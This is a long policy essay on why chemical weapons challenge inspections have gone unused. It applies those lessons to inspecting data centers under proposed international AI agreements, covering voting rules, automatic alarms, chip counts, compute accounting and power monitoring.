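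Greengarden argues that secrecy mattered less in Syria because victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks online. The videos could support an accusation, but they did not show where Syria stored its weapons. The United States revealed that it knew of three suspected sites when it bombed them in April 2018, and it could have named the same sites to the OPCW. This is a better reason to doubt the secrecy explanation.

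Governments may also fear that an inspection will find nothing and lose them much of the support for their accusation. Suppose the accuser is 95% sure that a site contains weapons, while a neutral Council member thinks the chance is 50%. Inspectors have a 60% chance of finding any weapons that are there, and they report none. If both governments reason correctly, the accuser will still be about 88% sure, but the neutral member's estimate will fall to about 29%.

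Greengarden answers that a state can request another inspection, because the convention sets no limit on the number. This is legally right, but a second request about the same site would be harder to defend politically, and the Council could consider whether the accuser was abusing its rights.

The clean results at Barzah did not restrain the accusing governments, but they gave critics of the strikes an argument those governments would rather have avoided. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official whom Greengarden quotes, had a similar concern about investigations of attacks, saying that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would have "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts".

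### Retaliation and the Council

A state that demands an inspection may face one in return. Russia answered questions about Navalny with questions of its own, and the Soviets had done much the same in the Standing Consultative Commission. Tucker's workshop listed fear of retaliation among the factors that would affect when the first request was made and which state it targeted. Countries with many secret military sites have more to lose from such an exchange.

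Greengarden proposes that several countries make the request together, so that the accused state has no single country to retaliate against. If the accused state did retaliate by requesting an inspection of its own, Greengarden expects the Council to block that request as frivolous. The Council's voting rule makes that much less certain, because blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. In 2016 only 28 members voted for the inspections at Barzah. If Syria had requested an inspection in the United States in return, those 28 could not have blocked it, even if all of them had been allowed to vote. The 13 members who opposed the Barzah decision or abstained could have let Syria's request through by not voting.

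For the same reason, a request against Syria would have been very hard to stop. Greengarden counts at least twelve Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the 2018 strikes. If those twelve had made the request together and the rule against accusers voting had applied to them all, at most 29 members could have voted, too few to block the inspection even if they were unanimous.

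China, Iran and Russia have raised a different objection, arguing that a state must exhaust every consultation procedure before requesting an inspection. The European Union replied that Article IX encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection, and that negotiators had softened "shall" to "should, whenever possible" in the sentence about consulting. The European Union has the better reading of the text, but a state that skipped consultation might still annoy members whose support it would want later.

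The main difficulty with the Council is winning its support after an inspection. An accuser needs only a few members on its side to get the inspection, but the Council normally needs a two-thirds majority to act on the findings. If it refers the case to the UN Security Council, a permanent member can veto sanctions, as Russia and China did over Syria in February 2017. A government may therefore be confident of getting an inspection but doubt that anyone would punish a violation the inspectors found.

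### Moved evidence and war zones

An accused state can use the days before inspectors enter to remove evidence, so an inspection may find little if the evidence is a few files or gas cylinders. This is less of a problem in the Iranian case. If Iran had kept just 2,000 tonnes of agent at one site, moving it in trucks that each carried 20 tonnes would have taken 100 loads, and American satellites might well have detected the traffic. But Iran could have spread a stockpile over many sites, and each would have needed its own request.

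Some evidence is also hard to remove. According to Greengarden, a forensic team found traces of mustard gas and sarin in a Kurdish village in northern Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, but it can react with wood, concrete and cloth to leave compounds that do not occur there naturally. Those compounds could help prove an attack, but they would be less useful for finding a warehouse of sealed cylinders, which might not leave any traces.

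The governments that ordered the inspections at Barzah accepted a much longer delay than a challenge inspection would have allowed. If their main concern was to limit the time available to hide evidence, a challenge inspection would have been the better choice.

War also delays inspectors and gives the host an excuse to delay them. After the chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, on April 7, 2018, the Fact-Finding Mission sent a team on April 12. Unexploded weapons and a hostile crowd kept the team out of the town for almost a week after it arrived in Syria. Danger remained a problem after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell. In March 2026, OPCW teams were relying on interviews and documents until it was safe to resume visits, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Any inspection in Sudan would face the same problem.

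But the OPCW sent teams to Syria despite the danger, and inspectors on a challenge inspection would have faced roughly the same risks. War also cannot explain why no state requested an inspection in Iran in 2000 or at Guantánamo Bay.

### Cheaper ways to press a suspicion

OPCW staff told the Council that governments had asked for other kinds of missions, rather than using the convention's formal procedures, because of "the nature of contemporary chemical weapons threats". They added that the formal procedures dated from "a different security and political environment". Over the previous decade, the OPCW had carried out these other missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain.

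These missions help explain why states have not requested investigations of alleged use either. When Britain wanted independent confirmation of the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018, it could invite experts to take samples without starting an investigation that had never been tried. An invitation is quicker to arrange, and the inviting government can limit what the experts examine.

An invitation cannot replace a challenge inspection when the suspected government controls the evidence. The experts who confirmed the poison in Navalny's blood in Germany could not search a laboratory in Russia. When the evidence is inside another country's buildings, the alternatives are mostly clarification requests and public pressure. In May 2026, France was still corresponding with the Council about the joint request over Navalny's death, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*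 (2026). The United States has dealt with Sudan through sanctions and direct talks. Sudan says it repeatedly invited American experts to investigate on site and that Washington declined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

The OPCW's Syria teams show the value and limits of the alternatives to challenge inspections. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders on Douma. A challenge inspection of a storage site could not easily have established that. Yet years of questions about Syria's declaration did not uncover everything Assad's government had hidden. After the government fell, searches found 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared program. OPCW teams confirmed their destruction in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy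 of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, but 19 of the 26 issues were still open the next month. A challenge inspection might have found the bombs sooner, but only if a government had known where to send inspectors.

### Disuse and deterrence

Tucker warned that the longer the mechanism went unused, "the more politically charged the process will become". The first request would now be a historic event, and other governments would expect unusually good evidence. In Europe, by contrast, governments began using their inspection rights within a year of agreeing to them, and requests soon became routine.

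This stigma helps explain why a government that had good reasons to wait in 2000 would find it harder to request an inspection in 2018. It cannot have caused the initial disuse, because the right to request an inspection was only three years old when the United States accused Iran in 2000.

Disuse also affects preparation. According to the OPCW, 51 of the convention's 193 parties had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors by May 31, 2025, 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies that inspectors could use, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. The staff said they were ready to carry out a challenge inspection, but that these gaps could seriously affect how quickly they responded. Inspectors normally serve for at most seven years, so most of those who train for a challenge inspection leave without taking part in one. The OPCW has recently begun rehiring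 some former inspectors.

A more favorable view is that no state has needed the right to request a challenge inspection because it deters cheating. Bolton called challenge inspections a deterrent, and a government planning a large secret factory has to consider that a rival could send inspectors. This deterrence is hard to measure, because there would be no requests whether the right deterred all cheating or states didn't dare to use it.

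Deterrence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several governments have publicly accused another party of breaking the convention. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining. The right to request a challenge inspection may have discouraged some states from building large production plants, but it did not deter Assad, who could see that no government had used it.

### The case for an inspection before the 2018 strikes

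A week after the Douma attack, which killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at Barzah and two sites outside Homs. Paul Walker, an expert on chemical disarmament at the environmental group Green Cross, asked why a government that knew enough to bomb the sites had not requested an inspection. Greengarden took up the question and argued that the United States and its allies should have requested one instead of attacking.

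The argument rests largely on Barzah, which was hit by 76 of the missiles even though two OPCW inspections had found nothing there. Syrian scientists said the center made medicines. Greengarden thinks Syria might have hidden chlorine from the earlier inspectors, since it had plenty of warning. A challenge inspection would have given Syria less time to hide anything and required a record of vehicles leaving the site, and an American observer could have checked that the search was thorough.

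Greengarden also casts doubt on whether bombing worked. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack, and aircraft were using the base again within hours. After the 2018 strikes, American officials said that much of Syria's stock was elsewhere, some of it possibly in schools and apartment buildings.

The timing was a manageable problem. Even if inspectors had landed on April 8, the morning after the attack, Syria could have kept them off the site for 108 hours. An 84-hour inspection would then have ended on April 16, two days after the strikes. The allies could have postponed the strikes to wait for it, which would have taken at least several days, or weeks if they wanted the final report.

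More importantly, an inspection would have served a different purpose from a strike. The allied leaders said they wanted to show that chemical attacks could not become normal. An inspection of a research center could not have punished the attack on Douma, and Syria's leaders might have seen it as a lighter penalty than the one they received the year before.

Barzah was also a poor place to look for proof. Greengarden suspects that it stored chlorine, but medicine makers use chlorine legally, and the convention does not list it. Syria could have restricted the chemical analysis to listed chemicals. If inspectors had found the cylinders anyway, they would still have needed evidence that Syria meant to put them in weapons. An inspection would most likely have produced another clean or inconclusive report.

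The complex outside Homs was a better target for a challenge inspection. American officials described its underground bunker as the main location of Syria's equipment for making sarin, which has no comparable civilian use and can leave lasting traces. A request to inspect the bunker would have tested that claim, but it would also have revealed to Syria which site interested the allies. Syria would not have had to record the trucks leaving the site for the first hours after the inspectors landed.

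Syria might have refused. Greengarden fears that this would damage the inspection system, but a refusal would have put Syria in open breach of the convention, whatever was in the bunker. Russia's veto would probably have kept the Security Council from doing more than it did about North Korea's refusal, but the allies would have had a stronger public case for whatever they did next.

So the United States had a good opportunity to request an inspection, but by April 2018 it was late to do so. A request in early 2017, when Syria was postponing the first visit to Barzah, would have had few drawbacks and would not have competed with plans for an attack. After Douma, the allies would have had to delay a military response for an inspection that none of them expected to change their minds.

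### What governments have said about it

Most of the explanations come from analysts. The United States is not publicly known to have said that it chose not to request an inspection of Iran to protect its sources, and Tucker offered this only as a possibility. Analysts also infer that states fear retaliation or an inspection that finds nothing, and governments behaved in ways consistent with both fears in earlier disputes. Officials have little reason to confirm these explanations, since a government that admitted it was afraid of being inspected in return would invite questions about what it was hiding.

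In public, governments have mostly defended the right to request a challenge inspection or argued about when a state may use it. The OPCW's leaders have reminded them that the decision to request one is theirs. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Arias said that only the parties could take "decisive action" on credible allegations.

The United States most likely did not request an inspection of Iran because it did not want to reveal its intelligence or did not know exactly where to send inspectors. The possible harm from an inspection that found nothing would have made either problem worse. Neither explanation fits Cuba's accusation about the American base at Guantánamo Bay, since Cuba knew the location. Cuba may have lacked evidence that would hold up under inspection, or it may have wanted to embarrass the United States more than to find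 out what was there. It also had reason to expect the United States to request an inspection in return. These explanations are guesses because so little information is public.

War only partly explains why no state requested a challenge inspection in Syria, and Executive Council votes cannot explain it. Governments had alternatives that could begin sooner and establish who had carried out the attacks, which was what they most wanted to know. They also knew that Russia would protect Assad from the Security Council whatever inspectors found.

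### Starting with a minor case

By 2002 some officials and analysts feared that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose all credibility unless a state used it soon, according to Tucker's workshop. One proposed remedy is for two friendly governments to base the first inspection on a real but minor doubt, such as whether one of them should have declared a chemical plant. The OPCW would learn how to run a challenge inspection, and the next state to request one would have a precedent.

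Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections only to resolve questions about possible non-compliance and requires states to avoid unfounded requests, so a request must rest on a genuine doubt. But two friendly governments can settle a minor doubt with a telephone call or an invited visit. Neither gains much by turning it into a formal accusation, and the host would become the first country to undergo a challenge inspection.

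A challenge inspection would also have drawbacks for the OPCW. In the Erehwon scenario, the OPCW had separate funding only for analyzing samples, so it would have had to cancel some routine inspections of chemical plants. Tucker also expected the first challenge inspection to influence all later ones. If it went badly, a future violator could cite it as a reason to distrust the procedure.

Practice inspections give governments most of the training that a real challenge inspection would, without an accusation, and Britain and others have held many of them. They do not remove the stigma of a real request, because everyone knows the suspicion is invented. All 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention would benefit if real requests became ordinary, but the first government to make one and the government inspected would take most of the risk, and no pair of governments is known to have volunteered.

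## Who could order an inspection of a data center

As of December 5, 2026, no publicly known international agreement gives a state or an international agency the right to inspect another state's data centers for forbidden AI training. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI risks, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quotation mentions inspections. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but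 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

An incident channel could carry a clarification request, but neither government has publicly promised to answer one. So far, rules on who could order an inspection exist only in proposals.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because it expects a superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement and acknowledges that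 governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. About 30 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the ban would stop the leading companies from training new models at their current scale. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site.

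Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But a hidden site with 10,000 of them, running at 40% of full speed, would reach the limit in about three days. If the inspection procedure took weeks, inspectors would often arrive after the training had finished.

The draft exists in two main versions. The web version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It describes itself as an illustration and says its writers are "not well-versed in international law". This version would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors. The later version, by Scher and colleagues, leaves most of the checking to the United States and China, with a smaller technical body to coordinate them. The two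 versions have similar inspection rules, but the councils that approve inspections are very different.

### From a tip to the gate

Article X of the web version lets any party request a challenge inspection. The agency's analysts can also bring a case to its Executive Council, so an inspection would not require a government to make an accusation. The OPCW's staff cannot do this, which is one reason the Sudan case stalled.

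The agency may inspect a suspected site if it has "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Because the article does not define "credible", the council could act on a single good source, such as an engineer who had worked at the site, but it could also call almost any evidence insufficient if it wanted to avoid a dispute.

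Article X would protect such an engineer. It bans retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and obliges the parties to offer them asylum. The engineer could report anonymously. An insider could reveal the location of a hidden site, which the United States may have lacked in the Iranian case. But the government that had promised not to punish the engineer would be the one running the secret project, and the details that made an anonymous tip credible might reveal who had sent it. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could also pay whistleblowers, but warn that other governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

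Once the agency calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to grant access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can have up to 108 hours after the inspectors land. During the 24 hours, officials from the agency or any party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Chemical weapons inspectors cannot search people on foot, and that limit would matter more at a data center, because a trained model can fit on a pocket-sized drive.

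The article does not explain how officials would reach the gate in time. In the Erehwon exercise, most of the inspectors landed the day after the host learned the location. Inspectors might have to live in the countries with the most data centers. There is a precedent in the INF Treaty, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recall in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

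The agency would choose a team from lists prepared in advance, and both the host and the state that called for the inspection must approve the inspectors. This should make the findings harder for either side to dismiss. But the host could reject the people most likely to find something, and the article has no rule for breaking a deadlock. It also does not specify who, besides the host, would approve the team when the agency's own analysts raised the case. Qualified people may also be scarce. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

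Under the web draft, no party would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year, although the council could change that number by majority vote. The limit would protect a country from harassment, but it would not make inspections routine, because each one would still require a suspicion and a vote. The inspection quotas for conventional forces in Europe, by contrast, let each country carry out inspections without justifying them.

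### Fifteen members or two

Under *Article III* of the web draft, the Executive Council has 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council" to order an inspection, which presumably means eight votes even if some members are absent. Neither article bars the accuser or the accused from voting.

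In the later version, the council begins with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues replaced the majority vote with consensus, so either country could block an inspection anywhere, including on its own territory. Keeping the majority rule would have made no difference, because a majority of two is two. If the United States suspected a building in China, it could inspect only with China's consent, and an inspection by consent needs no treaty. China could also block inspections in a friendly third country, and that country's accusers would have no vote unless they later joined the council.

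The veto would do more harm at undeclared sites, where inspectors would have no other way in, than at declared ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at declared sites, and according to MIRI's summary, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run there large enough to need monitoring.

A government might still agree to an inspection because a refusal would look like guilt, or because it feared an attack. Article XII of the later version lets a party sabotage or bomb the equipment as a last resort if it has "credible evidence" of work on superintelligence. The attacker should normally try sanctions and other pressure first, but does not need the council's permission. The council reviews the attack afterward, and since its decisions require consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.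 Either could therefore attack a data center in the other country without that country's consent, but would need consent to inspect it. If this affected a nervous government's decision at all, it would make force easier to choose than inspection.

### One dispute under four voting rules

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection would need the approval of 30 of the council's 51 members, and the council would have 96 hours to decide on a request. Once inspectors had started work and sent a progress report, the inspection would continue unless a majority of the council voted to end it.

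Suppose 45% of a council's members want an inspection, 25% oppose it and 30% would rather not take sides. Whether the inspection goes ahead depends on which council is voting.

| Council | Rule | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 41 members | Goes ahead unless 31 vote to stop it | 18 | 10 | 13 | Inspection |
| Test-ban treaty, 51 members | Needs 30 votes | 23 | 13 | 15 | No inspection |
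| MIRI web draft, 15 members | Needs 8 votes | 7 | 4 | 4 | No inspection |
| MIRI later draft, United States and China | Needs both | 1 | 1 | 0 | No inspection |

The last row assumes that one of the two countries is the accused. The OPCW does not let the accuser or the accused vote, but this would not change the result in the first row.

The web draft requires votes from 53% of the members, slightly fewer than the 59% (30 votes) required by the test-ban treaty. Both thresholds are much harder to meet than the OPCW's, under which an inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members (27%) do not vote to stop it. Yet no challenge inspection has taken place under the OPCW's rule, so an easy vote is not enough to get a procedure used.

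If the treaty had only two members and it took both to block an inspection, each could inspect the other whenever it liked, whereas under consensus either could stop any inspection. Probably neither would accept being inspected without a limit. A more realistic compromise would let each country make a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's consent, and that number could be the draft's limit of 20. Most two-party treaties already leave inspection to the parties themselves.

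Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a slower route in which national regulators would order the first inspections. Companies would report their large data centers and training runs to their own governments, and auditors would receive usage reports and eventually visit. An international agency would later hold trial inspections and monitor whether each country was enforcing its rules. Countries that refused to take part could not import the most advanced chips. This gradual approach would give inspectors experience before anyone had to accuse a foreign government. It would not help much against a government's own secret project, since the government would be inspecting itself.

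### An alarm instead of an accuser

In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research center at Uppsala University, published a proposal for inspections that no state would have to request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an international organization to monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful protector, so verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". A protector may explain why no state requested an inspection of Syria, but it does not explain why the United States never requested one of Iran.

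The wider design draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and inspectors from an international institution do the work in about 5%. In treaties with more members, institutional inspectors do it in 47% of cases. These inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

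The figures support a permanent inspectorate with remote sensors if many states join, and they support two-way inspections equally well if the only members are the United States and China. But they count what treaties provide for, and a common arrangement may not be effective. They also do not cover automatic triggers. The most obvious precedent for the monitoring is the test-ban treaty's planned network of 337 facilities for detecting possible nuclear explosions, but the treaty's negotiators let governments decide whether to send inspectors.

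Article XV of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, banned both interference with national technical means and concealment, so an AI treaty with many members would not be the first to protect these means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that it would be, and also report that every ban on interference in their data comes from a two-party treaty.

False alarms could overwhelm the system. Suppose 1,000 declared data centers send in data every day, and the system wrongly flags a site once in every 1,000 daily checks. That would produce 365 false alarms a year. If two sites a year cheated and the system caught both, only about one alarm in 180 would be real. To keep false alarms down to 20 a year, the system would have to wrongly flag each site no more than once every 50 years on average. Its operators could do this by ignoring all but the most extreme readings,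 but they would then miss more violations.

A moderate number of false alarms could be useful. If every large data center expected an inspection every few years because of some harmless irregularity, a visit would carry little stigma, as in Europe in the 1990s. But if inspections were limited to 20 a year, a government could use them up by setting off 20 harmless alarms in the spring, then start the forbidden training in the summer.

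With automatic triggers, governments would also have the political argument earlier, when they chose the settings. Those settings would soon go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, barely above the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but any further decline would require new limits.

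*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should revise such limits regularly, lowering them when a model matches earlier performance with less computing. In MIRI's later version, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country would have a reason to withhold approval if its data centers kept setting off alarms.

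The most serious weakness is that an undeclared site sends no data. Electricity records might reveal a large one, since 10,000 H100s draw about seven megawatts before cooling. But 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to stand out in an ordinary office building, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all. Chip records would help more. If a country had bought 50,000 chips and registered only 40,000, the gap would be good grounds for suspicion. But as with the mismatched plutonium in North Korea, inspectors would know that something was missing without knowing where it was, and they would still need a government or a whistleblower to name a building.

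### From an alarm to a visit

After an alarm, the suspected state can be questioned before inspectors are sent to the site. Article XI of the later version of MIRI's draft agreement includes a clarification procedure, in which the state must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days because AI develops quickly, and they think even five may be too long. They do not specify what the answer must contain.

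The steps below are the author's sketch of how such a procedure might handle one anomaly, and do not come from any treaty or published proposal. Suppose a declared data center has chips equivalent to 20,000 H100s, and its owner has reported that it only runs existing models for customers. Its power use normally falls by 40% at night, when there are fewer customers, but for three nights in a row it does not fall.

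If the normally idle chips were training a new model for eight hours a night at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²² FLOP a night and reach the draft's limit on the eleventh night. That leaves about a week to find out what is happening.

| Step | Time allowed | What the agency asks for | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 day | The reason for the high power use at night | A specific cause that the agency can check, such as a cooling fault |
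| Records | 1 day | Job logs, repair reports and electricity bills | Records that agree with each other and with the explanation |
| Remote check | 2 days | Readings from sensors already at the site | Readings that fit the reported work |
| Visit | 1 day | Access to the machines and staff | What inspectors find there |

The agency's staff would send the same standard question after every alarm, without a vote or a named accuser. If each of the first three steps settled 80% of the cases that reached it, 365 alarms a year would lead to about three visits. Those visits would count toward a yearly quota each country had accepted in advance, so the host could not veto them.

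The host would have to preserve all records from the moment the question arrived, and missing any deadline would lead directly to a visit. The staff could also skip steps if they had reason to think someone was destroying evidence. Without these rules, a violator could use the four days before the visit to invent an explanation and produce documents to match.

A violator might stop the suspected activity once questioned, as the Soviets did with their air defense radar in 1975. A data center could stop training on the day it was questioned and keep the partly trained model, so a return to normal power use should not end the inquiry.

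At an undeclared site, the agency would have no sensors and no earlier power readings to compare, and any records would come from a government that had already failed to report the building. The middle two steps would therefore be nearly worthless. Somebody would first have to tell the agency which building to ask about, and the agency would then have to go from the question to the visit within a day or two.

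## What inspectors could establish inside a data center

Inspectors might need to establish whether an undeclared building contains AI chips, or whether the owner of a declared data center has used its chips for a training run that the agreement forbids. Existing methods could usually answer the first question. The second is much harder to answer, because a training run leaves no trace in the machines.

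### Looking for chips

MIRI's draft agreement allows up to 16 H100s outside declared sites, so 17 in an unreported warehouse would be a violation whatever they were computing. Inspectors could prove it without seeing any code or data.

Inspectors could begin with the electricity supply. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts when the rest of the servers and the cooling are included, more than twice what the chips use by themselves. That is about as much as 20 average American homes use, and it hardly changes between day and night. A half-empty warehouse with such a load, and enough cooling equipment to remove the heat, would need an explanation.

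Inside, inspectors would look for hidden rooms by comparing the building's outer dimensions with its floor plan and following power cables and cooling pipes to where they end. They could also meter each electrical circuit and check that the readings add up to the total power entering the building. Parshall tried this kind of comparison on data from the Caltech campus, where the sudden extra load of a 16-chip site would have been five to seven times the background noise, even during the day. Metering would miss a room with its own generator, so inspectors would still have to walk around the whole building.

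Inspectors would then count the chips and read their serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate this as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year. If manufacturers had to register their sales, inspectors could also use the serial numbers to look up who had bought the chips and was supposed to still have them. But someone could swap the labels. H100s contain a secret digital key that could help identify them electronically, though Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the key would withstand an attack by a government.

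At a declared site, inspectors would compare the chips with the owner's list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with chips the United States has sold abroad, proposes reading a random sample of serial numbers and reviewing the inventory of each rack. The sample can be small. If 200 of 10,000 listed chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 150 chips chosen at random from the list would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a sample drawn from the list cannot reveal unlisted chips, so inspectors would also have to pick racks at random and check that every chip in them was listed.

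Power readings are a rougher check on the number of chips. By Parshall's figures, each H100 and its share of the server use about one kilowatt in practice, and cooling adds between 30% and 110%. A site with 1,000 chips could therefore draw from 1.3 to 2.1 megawatts. An owner with efficient cooling could run about 600 extra chips and attribute the extra power to inefficient cooling. Metering the cooling separately would remove most of this ambiguity.

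Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is much less encouraging about hardware lists modelled on the IAEA's inventories of nuclear material, rating their feasibility as low because no central body exists to demand them. This is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's rating, because they were assessing technical difficulty, and anyone allowed into the building can easily read a serial number.

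### A forbidden run in ten hours

Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Reaching the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft would then take about 29,000 chip-days.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days |
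| 71,000 | 100 megawatts | 10 hours |

A single run might not use 71,000 chips efficiently, but even at half the speed it would take less than a day. If inspectors had to give 24 hours' notice, as in one version of the draft, the owner of a 100-megawatt site could start the forbidden run after receiving the notice and finish it before they arrived. At the 1,000-chip site, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of arriving during a run, though the owner could stop it and delete the files.

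The run would also be a small part of a large site's work. In a 30-day month, 71,000 chips provide about 2.1 million chip-days, of which the forbidden run needs 1.4%. The owner could account honestly for 98% of the site's work and still hide the run in the rest. Inspectors at such a site would depend almost entirely on records kept before they arrived.

### Checking the records

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The owner logs every job, and inspectors try to confirm enough of the log to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The log alone proves little because an owner hiding a run could falsify it, but several further steps would make that harder.

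The owner could be required to commit to its records as they are created. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on the cables that connect a data center's computers to the outside world. The devices would compute hashes of all the traffic. Hashes are short digital fingerprints that do not reveal the data but would not match an altered version of it. The verifying side would store the hashes and the owner would keep the data. Months later, inspectors could ask for the data behind a particular hash, and the owner could not substitute more innocent data.

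Inspectors would need to check only a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one with *k* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the forbidden run had left false entries for 1.4% of a month's chip-days, about 220 checks would give a 95% chance of finding one. This assumes that each check reliably exposes a false entry, and most of the difficulty is in making checks that reliable.

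Inspectors would test an entry by repeating part of the job on computers that both sides trusted. For a training job, the owner might supply a saved copy of the model from Tuesday morning, the data the job used next, and the copy saved on Tuesday afternoon. If the trusted computers started from the morning copy and produced the afternoon one, the job probably happened as described. Small differences are normal when the same calculation runs on different machines, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how close a match must be.

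Successfully repeating a recorded job shows that it ran, but does not rule out other work alongside it. An owner could report that a real job took ten hours when it took eight, and use the other two for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem, because inspectors would need to predict how fast an honest owner could have done the job.

Inspectors could also check how a site's chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the constant updates that chips normally exchange while training a model together. A group working alone would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the cables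 and leaving cameras behind, without seeing any code.

The owner would lose business, since the slow connections might rule out services that handle images or video. Limiting connection speeds might also stop working as training methods change. MIRI's draft treats chips as one group if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, but Parshall finds that staying below this speed would hardly hinder a violator, except at the smallest sites. So the limits inside a declared site would have to be much tighter.

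### What a power meter can reveal

Power meters appeal to researchers because they can sit outside the machines, where the owner can't reprogram them. Three studies published in autumn 2026 give different impressions of how much inspectors could learn from the meters.

Chips training a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this rhythm to detect training. In simulations, their method recognized at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. Checking every five minutes would therefore produce about three false alarms a day at each site, so inspectors would do better to judge a whole day's readings together.

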